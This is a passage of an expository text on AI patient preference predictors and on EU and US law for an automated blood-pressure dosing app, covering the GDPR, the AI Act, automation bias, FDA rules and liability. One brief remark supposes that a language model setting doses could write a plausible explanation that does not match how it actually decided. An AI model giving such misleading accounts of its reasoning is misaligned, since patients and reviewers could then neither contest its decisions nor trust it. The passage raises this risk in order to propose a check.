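Marchegiani argues that a personalized predictor fails whether or not the patient's data contain her wishes. In Marchegiani's example, Alice is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralyzed. Suppose that a month earlier Alice wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could read the message themselves. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which is context that fine-tuning removes.

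If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model still produces an answer, using patterns in other people's text much as a population-based predictor does. It may phrase that answer in Alice's style, and her family would have no way to tell such a guess from a prediction based on her views.

The third possibility, which Marchegiani considers the most realistic, is that the evidence conflicts. For years Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often, so it would probably express the old view.

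Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search Alice's data and show her actual statements for and against life support, each with its date and source. Her family and doctors would then weigh them. The drawback is that searching her private messages could invade her privacy, for example by revealing an affair to her family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

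Her argument is strong when one message settles the matter, but evidence is often partial. Suppose 40% of people in Alice's position would refuse life support, and Alice's data contain three facts that are each twice as common among people who would refuse as among people who would accept. Any one of these facts raises the probability of refusal to 57%. Together they raise it to 84%, if they are independent. A relative who reads the three excerpts may see only weak hints, so a model that combines them correctly is of some help.

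Marchegiani could reply that the weight of each fact comes from other people's choices, so the prediction is still population-based. That is true, but a sister who reads Alice's remark about machines as a refusal also relies on what people usually mean by such remarks. The family would probably do best with both Alice's original statements and an estimate of the choice they suggest when taken together.

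Earp and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation for a prediction cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. Fine-tuned models cannot reliably trace an answer to its source, so the program should retrieve the original email instead of generating a description of it.

### A prediction is not a decision

Several philosophers object that even when a preference predictor is correct, the patient hasn't made a decision, just as a woman hasn't voted when a polling company correctly predicts her vote. Marchegiani reports the bioethicist Marco Annoni's view that a correct prediction doesn't respect a patient's autonomy unless she expressed the preference through some act of self-determination. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary".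 A person makes a decision by writing an advance directive, whereas her emails are only evidence of what she might decide.

Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences, and they see respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. This fits the usual order of standards, in which doctors and surrogates should first follow what the patient expressly chose, then what she would presumably have chosen, and only then her best interests. A predictor belongs at the second step. The objection therefore shows that a directive is better than a prediction, but S has no directive, and her husband's guess is no more an act of her will than a prediction is.

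Developers also have to decide whether the software should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the treatment that fits her deeper values. The two can differ, since a patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an intravenous drug that would save her life, although she wants to live. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should identify the treatment that fits her deeper values. This is a plausible reading of substituted judgment, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If the prediction differs from a test participant's own answer, the developers could claim that it fits her values better than her answer does.

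### Old data and changed minds

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. Suppose a model correctly infers a patient's past choice between two options 80% of the time, and 30% of patients have since switched. If the switches are unrelated to the model's errors, the model matches the patient's latest choice only 62% of the time.

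The same problem affects relatives' memories and old directives. Earp and colleagues argue that a model has an advantage because it could learn from messages the patient wrote in the last few weeks, when her relatives may not have spoken to her. They would also let people exclude material that no longer reflects them, such as decade-old social media posts.

Newer data don't help if the patient was wrong about how she would feel. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose posts consistently suggest she would rather be dead than live with a severe spinal cord injury. Many people with such an injury find their lives better than they had expected. A model that accurately reproduced her posts would also reproduce her mistake. Relatives can at least consider how other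 people have adapted, although substituted judgment may require them to follow her view anyway.

Nobody can fully check a prediction about an actual patient. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't confirm that she wanted this, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend comparing predictors and relatives on hypothetical cases. Where possible, they would also ask people who are close to losing capacity for their preferences, and ask again if they recover.

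### When the family treats the output as final

Blumenthal-Barby's team describes a woman, Ms. P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week and whose kidneys are beginning to fail. Suppose her children think dialysis would not help her, but the software predicts that she would want it. The children may have seen her quality of life decline in ways that her cheerful posts never showed. The team fears that such a family will treat a clear numerical answer as final. Doctors might too, because courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, and a predictor seems to be the purest form of substituted judgment.

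Earp and colleagues reply that using the tool should be optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it. They propose that families get counseling on how it works and that hospital policies leave responsibility with the humans. They also see a benefit when a family member disagrees with the prediction. A son who wants to continue treatment that the tool predicts his mother would refuse may have to ask himself whether he is acting on her wishes or on his own fear of losing her.

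An anonymous reviewer of the article by Earp's team warned that even a voluntary tool could make families feel obliged to use it. The team agrees and proposes small trials to measure this pressure. The trials could also test whether it helps to ask relatives for their own view and reasons before showing them the prediction. Displaying "62% likely to want dialysis" would also prompt more discussion than "she would want dialysis".

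Patients may care more about who decides for them than about how accurately their choice is predicted. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors: Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used* cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to make decisions for them. If Ms. P wanted her children to decide, letting them do so follows her wishes, even if software would have predicted her choice of treatment more accurately.

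### Best interests, or better directives

Some of these objections are weaker if doctors use predictions to apply the best-interests standard, which governs decisions when nobody knows enough about a patient's wishes. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could make such decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster, and that this would matter in intensive care, where these decisions are common. Information about other people is more appropriate here. Funer and Hempeler describe the best-interests standard as choosing what a reasonable person would want in the circumstances, and a survey of what people want is directly relevant to that.

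If 75% of people would refuse a treatment, that shows refusing is a reasonable choice, but not that it is best for a particular patient. Someone would still have to consider her pain, her chances of recovery and any wishes she can still express.

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people write advance directives as into predicting their choices. A directive is better evidence than a prediction, and it is the patient's own act. Digital tools could explain the choices, help people express their values and make it easier to update a directive after a new diagnosis. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticizes the field for racing to build ever more complex models on the assumption that more data will bring the models closer to patients' unknown wishes.

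Earp and colleagues answer that doctors have promoted advance planning for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that this planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. That is a good reason not to rely on directives alone, but the failures may come from how doctors and patients carry out the planning. Some of these failures, such as a directive that nobody can find, would also defeat a predictor that depends on the patient's data.

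The most promising proposal combines prediction with advance directives. Software would draft a directive from what it has learned about a person, who would correct and sign it while they still have capacity. Suppose it predicts that a 70-year-old man would refuse a ventilator. He might reply that he would accept one for two weeks if his doctors expected him to recover. His correction removes the error before it can harm him, and signing the directive makes it his own decision. But he might approve a well-written draft without thinking, so the program should ask him to explain his most important choices in his own words.

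### What the law leaves to the surrogate

The law lets a predictor inform a surrogate but gives it no authority to decide. That authority belongs to a person, who may be a relative, someone the patient appointed or a guardian named by a court, and it comes with duties. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many parts of the world a surrogate may not simply follow her own preference, or even do what she thinks best, but must apply substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. Others can ask for her reasons, give her new facts or challenge her in court if she ignores the patient's wishes. A predictor cannot owe such duties or be held responsible for breaking them.

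A prediction can still be relevant evidence. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review that addresses legal questions, notes that the patient's preferences are central to both substituted judgment and best interests. A surrogate could therefore consider a prediction under either standard, along with the patient's remarks, faith and past decisions. The weight given to the prediction should depend on how well the model has performed for similar patients and decisions. On the autonomy scale, this use is A1.

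Patients without a surrogate are the hardest case. They might gain most from a prediction, since nobody else can describe their wishes, but they also have no relative who would notice if it was wrong. Funer and Hempeler report a proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide for these patients. A guardian or another legally recognized decision-maker could instead use the prediction and remain answerable for the choice.

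A person could consent in advance, specifying which data the software may use, who may see the results and which of Rid and Wendler's three roles the prediction should have. Earp and colleagues think that hospitals should normally use the software if the patient is known to have wanted it. Her permission would resolve many of the privacy objections, though not those of friends whose messages are in her data. It would also settle how she wanted the decision to be made, because she would have chosen the method herself.

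As with the prompting programs that keep learning, however, she would be agreeing to results nobody can show her yet. Her instruction would be strong evidence that she wanted the prediction considered, but it would not make the prediction equivalent to her own treatment decision. Someone would still have to check that the prediction fits her situation.

Even modest instructions from S could have helped her family. She could have allowed the software to use her medical records and private messages but not her social media posts, asked that her husband and parents see the result, and named her husband to decide if they disagreed. If the software had then estimated a 55% chance that she wanted tube feeding, the family would have learned little about her wishes but would still have known whom she trusted to decide.

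## What the law requires in Europe and the United States

Several laws apply to software that makes decisions for a person's good. To see how they fit together, suppose a company sells the same blood-pressure app in Germany and in Ohio. Every morning, a 64-year-old woman puts on a cuff that sends her reading to the app. Every two weeks, the app can raise or lower the dose of her blood-pressure drug within limits the company has set. It tells her the new dose and sends a new prescription to her pharmacy. No clinician sees the change first, so the change is a delegated action, A3 on the autonomy scale.

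European law regulates the automated decision, the data used to make it, and the product. The United States has no general federal rule on automated decisions, so the app would mainly have to comply with the rules on medical devices and the state laws on who may practice medicine.

### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

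SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sends the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court set three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's score met all three. Banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score played a "determining role" and counted as a decision itself. The court reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA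 would not owe her one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The blood-pressure app probably meets the same conditions, since a new dose of a drug can affect someone's life at least as much as a refused loan. An app that only charted her readings would not meet them.

The company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a doctor approve each new dose. After SCHUFA, that may not be enough if the doctor simply accepts what the app proposes. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A court would therefore need to find out how the doctor uses the app's proposals.

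The approval rate alone would not show whether a doctor makes her own decisions. Suppose the app proposes 1,000 dose changes, 30 of them wrong. A careful doctor who catches 24 of the errors approves 97.6% of the proposals, while a doctor who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. The rates are close, even though only the careful doctor decides for herself. A court would learn more from how each doctor handled the 30 wrong proposals.

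### Explicit consent for health data

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban, so the woman does not have to object before it protects her. The ban has three exceptions. A company may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if she has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

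The rule is stricter for health data. A solely automated decision may use them only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. The company therefore can't rely on its contract with her to justify using her blood pressure. The GDPR also lets clinics use health data for ordinary care, and to save the life of someone who can't consent, but neither permission is enough for a solely automated decision. Her clinic can keep her readings on file without asking her, but it normally needs her explicit consent before software alone acts on them.

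The GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Read literally, this would count against insulin pumps for toddlers, even though good evidence supports the pumps and no parent could approve every dose.

A patient who uses the right to human intervention can also get help too late, because the GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to respond to a request. If the new dose makes the woman dizzy, she needs someone to review it that day. A well-designed app would let her return to the previous dose immediately, if that is medically safe, and tell her whom to call.

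### Whether people understand what they accept

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, but people often agree to terms they haven't read. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

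Participants in medical trials also misunderstand a good deal, even though they have more at stake than students joining a free website and trial staff have a duty to explain the study. In 2015 Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on what trial participants understood. About three-quarters knew that they could withdraw at any time, but only about half understood what a placebo was, and a similar share knew that chance would determine their treatment.

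The woman with the app could understand every sentence on the consent screen and still assume that her doctor checks each new dose. The company could test this by asking her, before she agrees, "Who looks at a new dose before you take it?" If she answers "my doctor", she has not understood the main thing she is agreeing to. A conversation would probably help her more than a redesigned form. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve consent and found that extra time talking with a staff member or an educator seemed to work best. A company whose app signs up thousands of people a week would have to pay for staff to have these conversations.

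### An explanation the patient can use

The woman can ask why the app changed her dose. The CJEU defined this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

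The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand them. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation has to be good enough for her to contest the decision, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to give one.

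The app could tell the woman that it raised her dose from 5 to 10 mg because her average over two weeks was 151/93, and that it would have left the dose alone if the average had been below 135/85. She might then realize that she had taken most of the readings right after climbing the stairs, which she would probably not have noticed from the formula alone.

This kind of explanation is easy to give if fixed rules determine the dose. If a language model chose the dose, it could write an equally clear explanation that did not match how it made the choice. Dun & Bradstreet's reference to equal weights had a similar fault if the Austrian court was right about the facts. The company behind the dosing model could check the explanation by rerunning the model with slightly different readings and reporting which changes altered the dose.

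A company may object that a full explanation would reveal its trade secrets. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that an authority or court can then examine the secret material in a closed hearing, without giving it to the patient. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information.

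### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticized it for moving away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the Commission's text, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would matter less for the blood-pressure app than for a lender, because of the separate rule on health data.

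The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text no longer appeared to change the structure of Article 22. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the changes that position would make to the GDPR, including to the rules on research and data breach reporting, and does not mention Article 22.

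None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form, although the European Parliament could reopen the question. Negotiations can begin only after Parliament adopts its own position, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained on 24 November.

Another part of the package could make it harder for an injured patient to get evidence. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* covers a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the Commission's proposals to four past disputes. In one, Uber drivers used their right of access to learn how the platform's software affected their work. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to disclose data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions. According to the study, the proposals could let a company resist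 such a request by arguing that the person wants the data for a lawsuit, not to protect her privacy.

A woman who suspects that the app gave her the wrong dose would be in the same position as the drivers. Only the company has the record of what the app read and why it changed the dose, and she might need that record to find out whether she has a case.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before they go on sale, a category that would normally cover an app that changes drug doses. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The clinic or company that uses the system must assign this oversight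 to people with the training and authority to do it.

Article 14 does not require a human to approve every decision. A clinician who monitors all the app's users, looks into unusual dose changes and can switch the app off might satisfy it, if she has enough time for them all. Oversight has to match the risks and the system's autonomy, so a drug that can dangerously raise potassium would need closer checks than one that mainly causes swollen ankles.

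These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in June 2026, ahead of the part on personal data, as Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* reports. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, including medical devices. An app already on sale by then would generally have to comply only after a significant design change. Until it has to comply, the EU's rules on medical devices still require its maker to assess and control the risks.

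### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Both the GDPR and the AI Act rely on a human who can correct the software. The AI Act mentions the danger that people will trust a system's output too much, which researchers call *automation bias*.

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 80% of the time when the suggested grade was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

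The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, and the radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed. Other studies find a smaller effect. In a 2012 review of research on automation bias, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a computer gave them wrong advice than when it gave them none.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but a habit of dismissing warnings makes it easier to miss an important one. Reviewers probably come to trust an app that is nearly always right and stop paying attention to one that often raises false alarms.

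The company could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Suppose it adds 20 wrong dose changes to the 1,000 that a doctor reviews and blocks them from reaching any patient. If she stops 16, her review offers real protection, but if she stops four, it offers little. The result would also help a court decide whether the decision is still solely automated despite her approval. As with tests of Stanford's supervisor, the planted errors should resemble the system's real ones.

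### When an app is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The blood-pressure app treats disease, so the company would need the FDA's authorization before selling it in Ohio.

Congress exempted some software that advises healthcare professionals, as long as they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on software for professionals, and it no longer intends to regulate some programs that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A version of the app that advised only the woman's doctor might escape regulation. But the exemption relies on the doctor's independent judgment, which Dratsch's experiment suggests is weakest when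 the software is wrong.

The FDA also revised its policy on *general wellness* products in the same month. Some noninvasive wearables may now estimate blood pressure without FDA authorization if their makers offer them only for wellness and not for managing a disease. A wristband that displays a blood-pressure trend for people interested in fitness could qualify. The company would need authorization to use the same wristband to set drug doses.

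A user may not notice the legal difference between a wellness product and a medical device. If a wellness band reads her blood pressure 15 points too low, a woman with high blood pressure may decide to skip a tablet. The company never told her to, so her decision does not make the band a medical device, but her risk is about the same as if an app had lowered her dose.

### Who may prescribe or give therapy

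FDA authorization would not allow the app to send prescriptions. Each state decides who may practice medicine, and software can't hold a medical license. Without a waiver like Utah's, the company and any doctor who let it use her name on the prescriptions could face action for unlicensed practice. The result is similar in Germany, because under the EU's legal definition a prescription must be issued by a qualified professional.

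The company might solve this problem in both places by changing what the app does. Her doctor could prescribe tablets at a dose of 5 to 10 mg, and the app could choose a dose within that range. Insulin pumps already work roughly this way. A clinician prescribes the insulin and the pump, and the pump adjusts the amount. The FDA has also cleared apps that tell people with type 2 diabetes how to change their insulin dose under a plan from their clinician. The woman would take the same tablets, but a doctor would have judged every dose the app can choose acceptable for her.

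The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill, would remove the need for this arrangement by letting an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the FDA had authorized it and the state allowed it to prescribe. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

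Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, talk to clients as a therapist would, or write treatment plans that they have not reviewed. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

The law would not affect the blood-pressure app unless the company added, for example, a chatbot that treated the woman's anxiety about her heart. It also exempts self-help material and peer support that do not claim to be therapy. Someone in Illinois can therefore still discuss her depression every night with a general assistant whose maker doesn't advertise it as a therapist. The ban stops companies from selling chatbots as substitutes for therapists but does little for people who already use them that way.

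### Health data outside the clinic

The GDPR protects the woman's readings in Germany no matter who collects them, but in Ohio their protection depends on how she got the app. HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, covers only certain organizations within the traditional health system (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025, *High-reward, high-risk technologies*). If her clinic provides the app, HIPAA applies to the clinic and to the company that processes the readings for it, but it usually does not apply if she downloads and pays for the same app herself.

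Corfmat and colleagues point out that private companies outside the health system also use phones and watches to collect data on diet, exercise and sleep. Combining such data can reveal more, as in the earlier example of an assistant that infers a pregnancy.

Other American laws fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their apps' privacy promises, and it requires many health app companies to tell users if anyone gets their data without permission. Washington State passed a law in 2023 that requires consent for many uses of consumer health data and lets people sue over violations. But individuals can't sue under HIPAA, even when it applies, because the law leaves enforcement to the authorities.

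### Who she can sue

Suppose the woman catches a stomach bug and loses a lot of fluid, which lowers her blood pressure. The app averages two weeks of readings, most of them from before she fell ill, and raises her dose without checking whether she has been sick. She faints on the stairs and breaks her hip.

In Germany her best claim is probably against the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. She has to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. She could argue that any safe app for changing these doses would ask about vomiting and diarrhea.

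The directive also makes her case easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume that the app was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume this if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, as long as she shows that a defect is likely. If the company is based outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the company's representative in the EU. But if she used a version that went on sale before the cutoff, she may have to rely on the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software alone was a product.

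She could also claim against the operator, which may be the same company or a clinic. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If the app acted without her explicit consent, that breach might support a claim, though the operator would argue that proper consent would not have prevented the fall. To claim against her doctor, she would normally have to prove negligence under German law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

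In Ohio, the developer has more ways to defend itself. The state's product liability law defines a product as tangible property, so the company could argue that an app isn't one, although the cuff clearly is. Courts in other states have reached different conclusions about software. If the product claim failed, she would have to show that the company was negligent.

The stricter the FDA's review of a device, the harder it is for an injured patient to sue the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump went through that review. Under a 1996 ruling, most claims can go ahead if they concern devices that the FDA cleared because they resemble an older product. The FDA's experts may be better than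 a jury at judging whether a design is safe overall, but their approval does not compensate patients whom the device injures.

| Whom she sues | Germany | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strict liability for a defective app sold after 9 December 2026 | Product liability if the app counts as a product, otherwise negligence; premarket approval may block the claim |
| Operator | Compensation for a breach of the GDPR; contract or negligence | Contract or negligence; no claim under HIPAA |
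| Clinician | Negligence | Malpractice |

In both Europe and the United States, a claim against the doctor depends on what she did. A doctor who prescribed the app for a frail patient against its instructions, or who ignored a warning, may well be liable. If she never saw the dose change and had no reason to expect trouble, it is hard to call her negligent. A doctor who approved the change would be easier to sue, even if she saw only what the app showed her and had 20 seconds for each case. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by adding a reviewer who can do little to prevent errors.

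### Injuries without a remedy

Sometimes the woman would have no good claim against anyone. For example, she might have forgotten a bout of vomiting and given the wrong answer when the app asked about illness. The app would then not be defective, its maker would not have been careless, and she would bear the cost of an accident that a doctor might not have prevented either.

She may also be unable to show that the app caused her fall, even if the app causes many falls. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 people like her would faint and fall in a year with ordinary care, and 125 do with the app. The app then causes 25 extra falls, but the chance that it caused any particular fall is only 20%. American courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 125 people could lose on these figures alone. The German woman would be better off if she could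 prove a defect, because a court can presume that the defect caused her injury when the injury is typical of that defect. The company could still try to rebut the presumption.

Other losses may be too small for a lawsuit. If the higher dose leaves her tired for a year, and she would have preferred slightly higher blood pressure and more energy, the app has optimized for a goal she didn't share. Few lawyers would take that case, and she may blame her age instead of the app.

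Regulators are better able to find such harms because they can require data on all users together. The 25 extra falls would show up clearly if the company compared a large group of its users with similar patients in ordinary care. No individual patient could make that comparison, and a company that expects lawsuits has little reason to make it voluntarily, but a regulator could require it as a condition of keeping the app on the market.
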